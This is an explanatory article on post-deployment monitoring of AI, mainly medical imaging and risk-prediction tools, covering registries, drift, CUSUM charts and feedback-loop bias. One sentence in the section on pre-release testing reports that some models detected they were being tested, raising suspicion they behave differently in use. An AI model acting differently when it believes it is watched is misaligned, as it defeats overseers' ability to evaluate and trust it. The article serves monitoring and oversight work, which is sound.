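# Safety dashboards and behaviour registries for monitoring AI systems in high-stakes use

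## What safety dashboards and behaviour registries are

A safety dashboard displays regularly updated measures of a deployed AI system's performance and safety. A behaviour registry collects records, in a common format, of what identified versions of AI systems did in use or in tests. A hospital's dashboard might show how often its scan-reading software agreed with its radiologists last month. The hospital might also send the underlying record of each scan to a registry that collects the same kind of record from other hospitals. Both tools are part of post-deployment monitoring, the measurement of an AI system after an organisation has put it into use. People propose them mainly for settings where errors do serious harm, such as medicine, mental-health support and driving.

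Neither term has a standard meaning. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the field's common terminology as nascent. "Dashboard" alone has several meanings. Vanderbilt University's VAMOS dashboard tracks the accuracy, fairness and drift of AI tools in real time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and correct answers. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) uses the word for a website that predicts how medical AI software will perform, based on public data from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses it for a display of benchmark scores, sorted by the kind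 of large-scale risk they relate to. Of the three dashboards, only VAMOS monitors tools in use in a hospital.

The term "registry" is used even more loosely. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses it for a repository of verified safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Other authors use it for a list of models or a collection of product descriptions.

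### Three kinds of record about one hospital tool

Aidoc sells software that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and alerts specialists to suspicious scans so they can read those first. Three kinds of data store could hold information about this software.

A system register lists which AI systems exist, who runs them and what for. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists has one. Its entry for Aidoc's intracranial bleed detector, *Aidoc ICH*, lists the product as a pilot at one NHS trust in east London, deployed on 22 May 2023, but leaves the product version blank. Aidoc's American product description, *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*, gives a version (ICH-02-RT), the intended users and the restriction to patients aged 18 and over, but like the register entry, it contains no scans.

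An incident database is a collection of reports of harm or near-harm. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that MAUDE, the FDA's database for medical devices, has fields for the device, the manufacturer, the type and date of the event, a description of what happened and the manufacturer's comments. A hypothetical entry for the bleed detector might describe a scan that the software failed to flag, a radiologist who reached it two hours late, and a patient who deteriorated in the meantime. The entry would not show how many scans the software handled without trouble, so it would not provide the exposure (the amount of use in which harm could have occurred) needed to calculate a rate.

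A behaviour registry would hold a record for every scan, the uneventful ones included.

### One record, field by field

*Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) sets out the record format of Assess-AI, a working registry of this kind from the American College of Radiology. Here is an invented head scan next to the specification's fields.

| Part of the record | Invented example | Fields in Assess-AI |
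|---|---|---|
| System and version | Aidoc bleed detector, ICH-02-RT | Manufacturer, model and software version, all required |
| Time | Scanned and analysed on 3 March 2026 | Date of the scan and date of the analysis, both required |
| Site | Hospital 017 | Identifiers that the College's software fills in |
| Input description | Head CT without contrast, woman aged 71 | Type of scan, body part, contrast, age and sex, all optional; scanner details from the image files |
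| Output | Bleed present | Name of the finding and the AI result, both required |
| Human response | Radiologist's final report: no bleed | Report text, required; radiologist's identifier, optional |
| Later outcome | Second scan next day: small bleed | None among the fields for AI results and reports |

The version field records which version of the software analysed each scan. An update therefore appears as a change from one record to the next, and an analyst can compare results before and after it. Analysts could not make this comparison with the British register because its version field was blank.

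In one of the specification's examples, a detector of collapsed lungs returns three results for a single scan (present, right side, large), and each result becomes its own row. Anyone who counted rows instead of scans would count that patient three times. The College prefers results in codes from a shared dictionary, although it accepts plain words. Shared codes remove the need to work out whether two vendors' wordings mean the same finding.

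The human response consists only of the text of the radiologist's final report. No separate field records whether the radiologist had seen the alert before writing it, so agreement between the report and the alert might come from independent readings or from the radiologist following the alert.

The missing outcome matters most. Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome used to judge a system's output. A radiologist's report is a surrogate ground truth, a stand-in for the correct answer, and in the invented case the report is wrong. The software's alarm looks false when compared with the report, but the next day's scan shows that the software had found a bleed the radiologist missed.

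### From records to a figure on a dashboard

The simplest figures need only one field. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) studied Aidoc's bleed detector on 332,809 head scans from 37 American radiology practices over the six months to May 2024. The software flagged 13,569 of them, a rate of 4.1%, or about one scan in 25. A hospital could plot that rate every week, and a sudden jump would be a good reason to investigate, but staff could not tell from the rate alone whether the flags were right.

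For that, an analyst has to pair each output with the human response. Suppose that 1,000 head scans pass through one hospital in a month. The software flags 40 of them. Radiologists report a bleed in 30 of those 40, and also in 6 of the 960 that the software did not flag. Three common figures follow:

- Positive predictive value, the share of flags that the reports bear out: 30 ÷ 40 = 75%.
- Sensitivity, the share of reported bleeds that the software flagged: 30 ÷ 36 = 83%.
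- Concordance, the share of cases in which the AI output agrees with a comparison source: (30 + 954) ÷ 1,000 = 98.4%.

Concordance is the highest of the three figures but the least informative here, because software that never flagged anything would still agree with the radiologists on the 964 scans without a reported bleed and score 96.4%. Any mistakes by the radiologists also affect all three figures. If 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms were really bleeds that the radiologists missed, the actual positive predictive value was 80%.

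To get the same figures for one software version, scanner or age group, the analyst filters the records and repeats the division. The optional fields are useful here, since a hospital that leaves out patients' ages cannot check whether the software does worse on older patients.

A monitored measure also needs an alarm threshold, which is the value at which someone has to investigate. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) gives an example for software that assesses coronary arteries from CT scans. If the acceptable positive predictive value were 0.75 to 0.85, a fall below 0.72 over at least 50 consecutive cases or two review cycles would trigger a formal investigation. A statistically significant fall below 0.70 might require recalibration or limited retraining. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper describes its templates as conceptual and not validated.

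### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test AI systems before release on data gathered in advance, usually under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues call such tests valuable but inherently limited, and the results can be a poor guide to later performance for several reasons.

Software's positive predictive value depends partly on how common the condition is, which varies from place to place. If the invented hospital's software were used at a clinic where bleeds are a third as common, with the same error rates, it would catch 10 of the clinic's 12 bleeds per 1,000 scans and raise about 10 false alarms among the other 988. Its positive predictive value would drop from 75% to about 50%. Ardic and Dinc make the same point about software that screens heart tracings, where a modest change in how common a disease is can greatly alter the number of referrals.

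Changes in equipment can also affect how an AI tool performs. Software that reads heart CT images can depend on the scanner's manufacturer and how the scanner reconstructs the image, while software that reads heart tracings can depend on the recording device's sampling rate and filters. A tool that passes a check at installation may therefore perform differently later. A speaker in Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* observes that radiology departments replace scanners and revise protocols over time, which changes how AI tools perform.

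Developers also update the AI itself. *From model failure to system harm* reports a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had changed software version at least once. Test results for the old version are weaker evidence about the new one, and how much weaker depends on what the developer changed.

The last difficulty mainly affects generative systems such as chatbots, which can give different outputs for the same input. A safe answer in one test therefore does not guarantee a safe answer to the same question later. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. People also use general-purpose systems in ways that no tester foresaw. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that connecting a model to another tool, such as a web browser, may change its performance.

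### NIST's definition and six categories

NIST's report AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) gives the fullest official account of what monitoring involves. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system has entered at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider matters such as how many firms have adopted AI. The report divides monitoring into six categories, and the right-hand column of the table adds examples for the bleed detector.

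| Category | NIST's question | Possible measure for the bleed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of bleeds that it flags |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Delay between scan and alert |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | How often radiologists dismiss alerts |
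| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with images |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Use on patients under 18 |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of patients benefit less |

A registry with fields like those of Assess-AI mainly serves the first category. It might catch some use outside the approved age range if hospitals fill in the age field, but it provides little information about security or how staff work with the software.

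NIST's report mainly finds that best practices and validated methods for monitoring are still at an early stage, although people across the field agree that monitoring is needed. This finding is based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. The report is a careful record of what practitioners think and what researchers have published, but NIST did not test any monitoring methods. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, while security took up a larger share of the papers.

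### Who has proposed what

Most proposed "registries" would describe AI systems without recording what they do case by case. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep databases of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would register a model before public deployment and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security, the results of the developer's own evaluations and a summary of how the developer monitors it after release. Developers who failed to comply would face fines set as a percentage of turnover, and businesses would have to verify that any frontier model they used was registered. The paper compares this with existing registers of chemicals, drugs and nuclear materials. The database would be a system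 register, from which a government could learn which models exist and who is responsible for them.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit, runs a public registry of model cards, which are standardised product descriptions that vendors fill in. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* lists 36 supporting organisations, including Aidoc, and its completed example is the description of the bleed detector quoted earlier. When the registry launched, Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* reported that a mostly automated review would check whether each card was complete and followed the instructions. CHAI does not verify that the product performs as described, and a hospital still has to try it on its own patients.

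*Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2023), since revised to fit the European Union's AI Act, gives performance a larger place. It proposes a public registry of standardised audit results, grouped by intended use so that buyers can compare similar systems. For example, companies advertise the distance their self-driving cars cover between crashes, but the cars may drive mostly in good conditions, while people drive in all conditions. The paper therefore proposes a figure for conditions typical of human driving. Providers would run these automated audits themselves, to a standard set by a public office, which is closer to standardised self-testing if an audit means a check by someone other than the people who produced the figures.

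*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes information about where companies have built a model into products, how people use those products, and the incidents and wider effects that follow. Under its proposal, governments would ask for figures such as the volume of use by industry or the minutes per month that a model was unavailable. The paper argues for linking the three kinds of information. A hundred reports of harm suggest a much higher rate of harm if a product handled ten thousand requests than if it handled a billion, but different organisations currently hold the incident reports and the usage figures. The paper acknowledges that users expect privacy, that usage figures are commercially sensitive and that someone has to pay for the monitoring.

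Ardic and Dinc argue that a hospital should have one dashboard for both its regulators and its own managers, because parallel systems duplicate work and blur responsibility. It would show performance over time, results for subgroups of patients and types of equipment, the number of alerts and the work they cause, and the software version in use. Each site could export a one-page summary every month. It is uncertain whether one display can satisfy both audiences, and Ardic and Dinc note that hospitals in the EU may not know which monitoring outputs count as regulatory reports and which as internal documents. There is little published experience that might settle these questions. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), whose team at the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice, found few practical accounts of monitoring in the literature.

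## What the statistics of monitoring can and cannot detect

Some of what a dashboard can detect can be calculated, even where practical experience is scarce. The number of cases needed to distinguish a real deterioration from chance depends on the original error rate, how much it has risen and how many false alarms staff will tolerate. This calculation also requires that someone eventually learns the correct answer for each case. Often nobody does, and sometimes the AI system's own warning changes the outcome that would have shown whether the warning was right.

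### Three kinds of drift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides drift in medical AI into covariate shift, label shift and concept drift.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. A hospital that opens a ward for elderly patients will send more older people's scans to its bleed detector, but the correct answer for any given scan will be the same as before. Label shift is a change in how common a condition is, without a change in how cases with or without it look. Dolin and colleagues give seasonal flu as an example. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers while the inputs stay the same. Suppose software uses patients' records to predict their chance of returning to hospital within 30 days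 of discharge. If the hospital starts sending nurses to visit patients at home, patients with the same records as before become less likely to return, and the software's predictions become too high.

Staff can detect covariate shift without ground truth by comparing this month's patient ages, scanners or image properties with last year's. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitoring system built on such data. The system tracks how stable the inputs and outputs are, and how far the predictions have moved from a baseline recorded at installation. In the paper's example, a scanner received a software update in week 6, and the divergence score, which doesn't require correct diagnoses, crossed its threshold in week 7. Staff paused the AI tool and fixed the image processing,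 and the scores were back to normal in week 10.

Label shift shows up only indirectly, in the software's outputs. The invented hospital in the previous section had 36 reported bleeds per 1,000 scans, and its software raised 40 flags, 30 of them correct. Suppose the flags fall to 20. If the software still catches five in six bleeds and wrongly flags about 1% of the other scans, the number of bleeds must have fallen to about 12. Dolin and colleagues mention black box shift estimation, a method that uses this reasoning to estimate the size of a label shift from unlabelled data. But the flags would also fall to 20 if there were still 36 bleeds and the software now caught only 10 of them. The dashboard would show the same drop for a harmless change in the patients as for a disastrous failure of the software, and only checked diagnoses could show which had happened.

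Under concept drift, the model receives the same records and makes the same predictions, but the outcomes differ, so the drift cannot be detected from inputs or outputs.

Input drift does not always reduce performance, either. If the patient population gets older, the bleed detector may still read scans as accurately as before. A monitor that tracks only inputs can therefore miss a collapse in performance or raise an alarm when performance is fine.

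### The risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart

Where outcomes are available, staff still have to tell a deterioration from a run of bad luck. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does this with a running total that changes after every case. E. S. Page devised it in 1954 for factories. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted it to surgery, where some patients are far more likely to die than others. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI imaging models, and a British trial used such charts with the dashboard described in *Newton’s Tree’s Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*.

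The chart weighs two hypotheses against each other. Under normal performance, a case has probability p of a positive result, which here means an error or some other unwanted event. Under the suspected deterioration, the odds of that event, p/(1 − p), have been multiplied by R, which makes its probability Rp/(1 − p + Rp). Dividing the probability of the actual result under deterioration by its probability under normal performance gives:

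- R/(1 − p + Rp) if the event happened
- 1/(1 − p + Rp) if it did not

The score W is the natural logarithm of this ratio. With y = 1 for an event and y = 0 for none, a single formula covers both results, and *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives it in this simplified form:

W = y·log R − log(1 − p + R·p)

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the evidence from successive cases can simply be added up. The running total S follows the rule

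S = max(0, previous S + W)

and the chart gives an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold.

Because the CUSUM cannot fall below zero, a long run of good results does not build up credit that would delay detection of a later deterioration. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated series of patients with a 10% risk of death and put six deaths in a row just before patient 100. At patient 100, the CUSUM was over its limit in every series. In an earlier simulation of the same scenario, a chart that plotted expected minus observed deaths, without a floor, was over its limit in 32% of series.

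Suppose that the bleed detector is expected to miss 10% of the bleeds that radiologists report, and that the hospital wants to know whether the odds of a miss have doubled. Each reported bleed is a case, with p = 0.10 and R = 2, so 1 − p + Rp = 1.1. A miss adds 0.693 − 0.095, or about 0.60, to the total, and a detected bleed subtracts about 0.10. After a single miss, seven detected bleeds bring the total back to zero. Seven misses in a row raise it from zero to above an illustrative threshold of 4.

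Doubling the odds raises the miss rate from 10% to 18.2%. The total then grows by an average of 0.182 × 0.598 − 0.818 × 0.095, or about 0.03, per case and takes roughly 130 cases to reach 4. The invented hospital has 36 reported bleeds a month, so the alarm would come after about three and a half months. By then the software would have missed about 11 more bleeds than it would have at the 10% rate.

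Smaller deteriorations can go undetected for much longer. If the miss rate rose by a quarter, to 12.5%, the average score would still be slightly negative, so the total would keep falling back to zero. With these settings, the total climbs steadily only when the true rate is above 13.75%. Steiner and Woodall simulated a rise in the death rate from 10% to 12.5% after patient 100. Even a chart designed to detect exactly that change would have signalled by patient 200 in only 15% of series.

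The method is called "risk-adjusted" because p can differ from case to case. Steiner and colleagues studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, where the estimated risk of death ran from 2.5% to 86%. In their chart, the death of a patient with the lowest risk adds 0.67, while the death of a patient with a roughly even chance of survival adds 0.26. An unadjusted chart signalled that trainee surgeons were outperforming their colleagues and that one experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared after the adjustment, because the trainees had been getting the lower-risk patients.

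AI systems face the same problem with case mix, the make-up of the cases they receive. A hospital that begins to accept difficult transfers from its neighbours may see more errors even though its software has not changed. Adjustment is only as reliable as the model behind p, and Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons who judge risk subjectively can inflate it, knowingly or not, so that their results always look better than predicted. A vendor that rated the difficulty of its own software's cases could do the same. Even with a sound model, a signal means only that more events occurred than expected. Steiner and colleagues want an independent clinician to examine the deaths behind each alarm, since the cause may be a risk factor that the model left out, or poor care before or after the operation.

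### False alarms against delay

Even if performance stays the same, the total will eventually cross any threshold by chance. Statisticians therefore describe a chart by its average run length, the average number of cases before an alarm. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains that a good threshold makes this number large while performance is normal and small once it has worsened, and that these two aims conflict.

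For an expected risk of 10% and R = 2, Steiner and Woodall set the threshold at 3.4, which gives a false alarm about every 1,300 cases, or every three years at the invented hospital. Raising the threshold to 4 would nearly double that interval and add only about 20 cases to the delay in detecting a real doubling of the odds. This is because the interval between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows roughly linearly. Steiner and colleagues chose 4.5 for their heart centre. On average, that gave a false alarm every 9,600 patients, or about nine years, and detected doubled odds after 215 patients, or about ten weeks.

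Small sites face a much worse trade-off because they wait longer for each case. The clinic in the previous section sees 12 bleeds a month, so it would need 11 months to collect the 130 cases that the invented hospital sees in three and a half months.

These calculations also depend on knowing how the measure behaves when nothing is wrong. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a system for auditing the fairness of clinical risk models, reports a test of a CUSUM chart on data with artificial drift. The chart tracked a fairness gap between patients with commercial insurance and patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. At the middle of three thresholds, it missed the drift in 8 of 48 runs. Seven of those misses came from runs that shared one random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's chance elements, and all 27 false alarms came from runs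 with another seed. A threshold tuned on one population can therefore be too sensitive or too slow for another. *KAISEN* also points out that the average delay makes a strict threshold look better than it is, because the average excludes runs in which the chart never detects the drift.

### Rare harms, small groups and many charts

A CUSUM works only for events common enough to have a measurable rate. The record may contain no cases of the gravest harms, and a clean record only limits how high their true rate is likely to be. If each case carries a probability q of harm, the chance of n harmless cases in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 scans without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Software that harms one patient in 1,000 on average would have a 37% chance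 of harming no one in those scans.

Bringing the bound down to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 harmless scans, which is two and a half years' work for the invented hospital. A registry can reach that number much sooner. Rohren and colleagues gathered 332,809 scans from 37 practices in six months. If none had led to harm, the bound would be near 1 in 110,000. This is perhaps the best statistical reason for having registries.

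The bound for all patients says little about any particular group of them, as a year of harmless scans at the invented hospital illustrates:

| Patients | Harmless scans in a year | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| A group making up 5% | 600 | 1 in 200 |
| A group making up 0.5% | 60 | 1 in 20 |

Only cases that someone checked for harm count towards n. If reviewers notice only half of the harms, the upper bound on the harm rate doubles. A new software version may reset the count to zero. The calculation also needs the number of harmless cases, which collections of news reports don't include.

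Giving each small group its own chart increases the number of false alarms. If a single chart gives one false alarm every three years, 20 unrelated charts give one about every eight weeks. To get the combined rate back to one every three years, the hospital would have to raise each threshold by about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. In the example with doubled odds, that adds about 100 cases to the delay on every chart, for a total of roughly 230. A group with a tenth of the invented hospital's bleeds would take more than five years to reach that many cases.

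Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. These methods detect more problems than methods that guard against any false alarm, because they tolerate some false alarms. But they cannot make up for having too little data on a group with 60 patients.

### Late and missing outcomes

Many outcomes are known only weeks after the prediction, and a dashboard can mislead if it uses them too early. In the readmission example, staff learn that a patient has returned on the day it happens, but can confirm that a patient has stayed well only on day 30. If the dashboard enters each result as soon as it is known, the first 29 days of monitoring will contain only readmissions, and the chart will give an alarm almost at once. If it instead counts everyone who has not yet returned as a success, recent performance will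 look better than it is. The safe method is to enter every patient's result on day 30, though this adds another month's delay.

Outcomes that never arrive are a more serious problem, particularly when the AI output influences which cases get checked. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) relates this to verification bias, an old problem with diagnostic tests in which the test result affects whether the patient has the biopsy that would show if the result was right. If doctors look twice at flagged scans and once at the rest, they will find the software's false alarms more reliably than its misses.

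When ground truth is scarce, a surrogate can stand in for it. Dolin and colleagues list billing codes, laboratory results, and 30-day readmissions in place of 90-day ones. But surrogates can drift too, and a change in billing rules might look like a change in patients' health.

Another method is to check a random sample. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend this for AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other AI systems. Clinicians would review randomly chosen cases that the judge had not flagged to estimate how many problems it misses. The method is sound but takes a lot of work when misses are rare. At the invented hospital, 6 of the 960 unflagged scans had a reported bleed, so more than half of random samples of 100 would contain none of them.

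### When a correct warning looks wrong

Suppose the readmission software flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return to hospital without extra follow-up. Staff arrange early follow-up appointments for all 100 and so prevent half of the readmissions. Twenty patients return, and the dashboard shows a positive predictive value of 20% instead of 40%, even though the software's predictions have not become less accurate.

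If staff come to trust the software more and act on more of its warnings, the figure will fall month after month, as it would under real drift. According to Feng and colleagues, the share of unflagged patients who stay well can be biased upwards, which can delay the detection of a real decline.

The simplest remedy is to monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment, since the warning did not alter their outcomes. But untreated patients mostly have low predicted risk, so their overall error rate is a poor guide to everyone's. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore compare patients with the same prediction. For example, they check whether about 20% of the untreated patients whom the model gave a 20% risk had the event, and whether that share has changed. They show that this comparison is valid under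 either of two assumptions.

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same prediction, and the same values of any other recorded factors that the analysis includes, the treated and untreated would have fared alike without treatment. This fails if a doctor treats someone who looks frail in a way that no record captures.
- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use unrecorded information, provided that the resulting error stays the same. If untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% always do five percentage points better than such patients in general, the five points cancel out when an analyst compares one year with the next.

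The monitoring data cannot confirm either assumption. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues had doctors' treatment habits change at the same moment as the model's performance, and the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%. They consider this coincidence unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model began to fail. But a single outside event can change both patients and treatment, as the paper's own case study suggests.

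The case study simulated monitoring a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using past records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. Monitoring began in December 2019. The running total started to climb in May 2020 and triggered an alarm late that year. Feng and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, infection had affected many patients' health, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. This last change may have happened at the same time as the other two.

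Doctors' trust in the software also affects how quickly the chart detects deterioration. In further simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Detection then took much longer if the deterioration was concentrated among high-risk patients, because almost none of them remained untreated. Trust made little difference when low-risk patients were affected as well.

A hospital could avoid some of these assumptions by choosing at random who gets follow-up. In the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues compare six ways to monitor the readmission software, pairing each of three measures with each of two data sources.

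| What the chart monitors | If the hospital randomises follow-up | If doctors decide as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Every patient must have some chance of each option | The same, plus conditional exchangeability and a preliminary study of how doctors decide |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | As above, plus a limit for each subgroup | As above, plus a limit for each subgroup |
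| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any chosen subgroup | No further assumption | Conditional exchangeability |

The charts of predictive values rely on weighting. A patient who had a one-in-four chance of receiving the care they got counts as four patients, representing themselves and three similar patients who received something else. The weighting fails if some patients have no chance of receiving one of the options, which becomes more likely as the software improves, because doctors follow it more closely. Charts of over-extreme risks don't need weights, but their alarms are harder to interpret, because the model may have been badly calibrated in some small group from the start.

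Feng and colleagues tested the options in twelve simulated settings, with the false-alarm probability set at 10% over 4,000 patients and a deterioration at patient 500. An uncorrected chart was inconsistent, and in some settings it was among the slowest to detect the deterioration. It was the fastest when the whole population was affected, but only because deploying the software had already lowered the observed predictive value before the deterioration began. Of the corrected charts, those that tested for overly extreme risk predictions detected deterioration most reliably. Randomising follow-up sped up detection only when the deterioration affected patients who received follow-up, because ordinary care already supplied plenty of patients who did not.

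On this evidence, a hospital may not need to randomise anyone, and Feng and colleagues call the chart of over-extreme risks under ordinary care a reasonable choice for their example. That conclusion depends on conditional exchangeability, which the simulations assumed. The 2022 method also assumes that staff can say clearly who was treated and that outcomes are known immediately, although a readmission takes up to a month to appear.

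### The argument for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues want statistical tests with stated error rates to become the standard way of monitoring predictive AI in medicine. They describe current practice as manual, sporadic and reliant on averages that can hide failures in particular groups. Clinicians may notice a decline in performance only after it has done harm. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools included a plan for surveillance after release. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some of the other tools may have plans that aren't in their documents. In its guidance, the FDA calls for statistically valid monitoring in real use.

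The proposed method has two stages. The first tests whether patients, outcomes or the relation between them has changed since deployment. If so, a second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount or below a required minimum. Analysts then look for the patients most affected. A further test can detect errors that have become concentrated in one group even when overall accuracy is unchanged.

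Dolin and colleagues prefer this to three alternatives. Continual learning, in which the model keeps updating itself, must be given correct answers frequently and leaves no fixed version to audit. Bayesian change-point detection, which repeatedly updates the probability that a change has occurred, depends on prior estimates that hospitals rarely have. Conformal prediction, which checks whether predictions still fit the pattern of earlier cases, tends to signal a problem after performance has fallen and does not identify who is affected.

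The paper is right that someone who glances at a monthly average and decides whether to worry is also running a test, with error rates that nobody has calculated. But the proposed tests are less reassuring than the paper suggests, especially when they find nothing. If the clinic with 12 bleeds a month requires its software to catch at least 90% of them, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would declare a failure only after four or more misses in a month. If the software had fallen to 80%, and so missed twice the allowed share of bleeds, that would happen in only about one month in five. In the other months, the clinic would follow the paper's decision rule and "Accept H₀", the hypothesis that performance is adequate.

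Dolin and colleagues recommend one of their tests for demonstrating sustained performance, but failing to find deterioration does not show that performance has been sustained. To show that, the clinic would have to start from the hypothesis that the software is inadequate and collect enough evidence to reject it. If the software must detect at least 90% of bleeds, this takes at least 29 bleeds without a miss.

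The two-stage design can also miss concept drift, which cannot be detected without ground truth. A hospital that relied on label-free tests in the first stage would never reach the second when concept drift occurred. The tests for changed data can flag trivial differences because, unlike the performance tests, they include no tolerance. They check whether the data from two periods are identical, and a large hospital will nearly always find some difference.

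Repeating a test also makes false alarms more likely. Most of the tests the paper lists, such as the t-test, are designed for a single comparison. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every week on fresh data, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dolin and colleagues know this and mention methods for repeated testing, while Feng and colleagues' charts set one false-alarm probability for the whole monitoring period. Monitoring tests should still have stated error rates, but they need to be designed for continuous use.

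Some of the objections to rival methods also apply to the proposal. Dolin and colleagues criticise conformal prediction for assuming that the order of cases does not matter, because correlations between patients at the same site or in the same week can violate that assumption. Their own tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which the same correlations violate. Continual learning, another rival method, can be used alongside monitoring. In the nausea study, Feng and colleagues also kept retraining a version of the model on 40% of new cases while monitoring it on the other 60%, and the chart gave no alarm.

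Dolin and colleagues say little about outcomes that the software's own warnings have changed, and they leave causal analysis to future work. A test could therefore show with great confidence that the positive predictive value had fallen from 40% to 20% in a hospital where the software was working perfectly and its warnings had changed the outcomes. They also argue for their proposal without testing it in a hospital. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews of the field and found that monitoring was widely recommended, but that thresholds for action were weakly standardised and there was little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

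Dolin and colleagues also exclude generative AI, for which even defining a correct answer may be hard. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose extending the risk-adjusted CUSUM to generative AI by charting how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge that grades its output, such as automatically written medical notes. A rise in disagreement could mean that the judge, the note-writing system or the case mix has changed. Staff can check the judge by having it rescore a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded.

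## Tests of monitoring methods on hospital data

Several teams have tested monitoring methods on hospital data, mostly by replaying stored records. They feed past scans or admissions through an AI system as if the cases were arriving now, and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. A replay puts no patient at risk, and researchers can plant a fault in the data and count how often the monitor detects it. In a recent British test of a dashboard called FAMOS, researchers replayed stored chest X-rays but did not plant a fault.

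### FAMOS at two NHS sites

FAMOS, the Federated AI Monitoring Service, is part of a platform from the company Newton's Tree that lets hospitals run and monitor AI tools from different vendors. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 stored images at one NHS site and 564 at another. Some of the authors, including the chief executive of Newton's Tree, work for the company and so had an interest in the result.

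Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), included the study in AI Airlock, its programme for working out how to regulate medical AI. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* names the sites as Leeds and Glasgow and the vendors as Qure.ai and Annalise. The paper identifies the sites only as site 1 and site 2, but its descriptions of their staff match Leeds and Glasgow respectively.

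"Federated" means that each hospital's data stay at the hospital. The software processed X-rays inside each hospital's network and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard, on average 20 seconds after an image came in. This design lets a hospital look into its own cases, a vendor see trends for its product at every site, and a regulator see combined trends for all products.

But central summaries help only with questions chosen in advance. For anything else, analysts need the hospital's own data. The platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the team did not extract Glasgow's in time, so the paper reports two of its three signals for Leeds only. The MHRA's interim account had described four clusters among Glasgow's images, which probably reflected the four hospitals the images came from. It called for further analysis to confirm this, but the final paper includes none.

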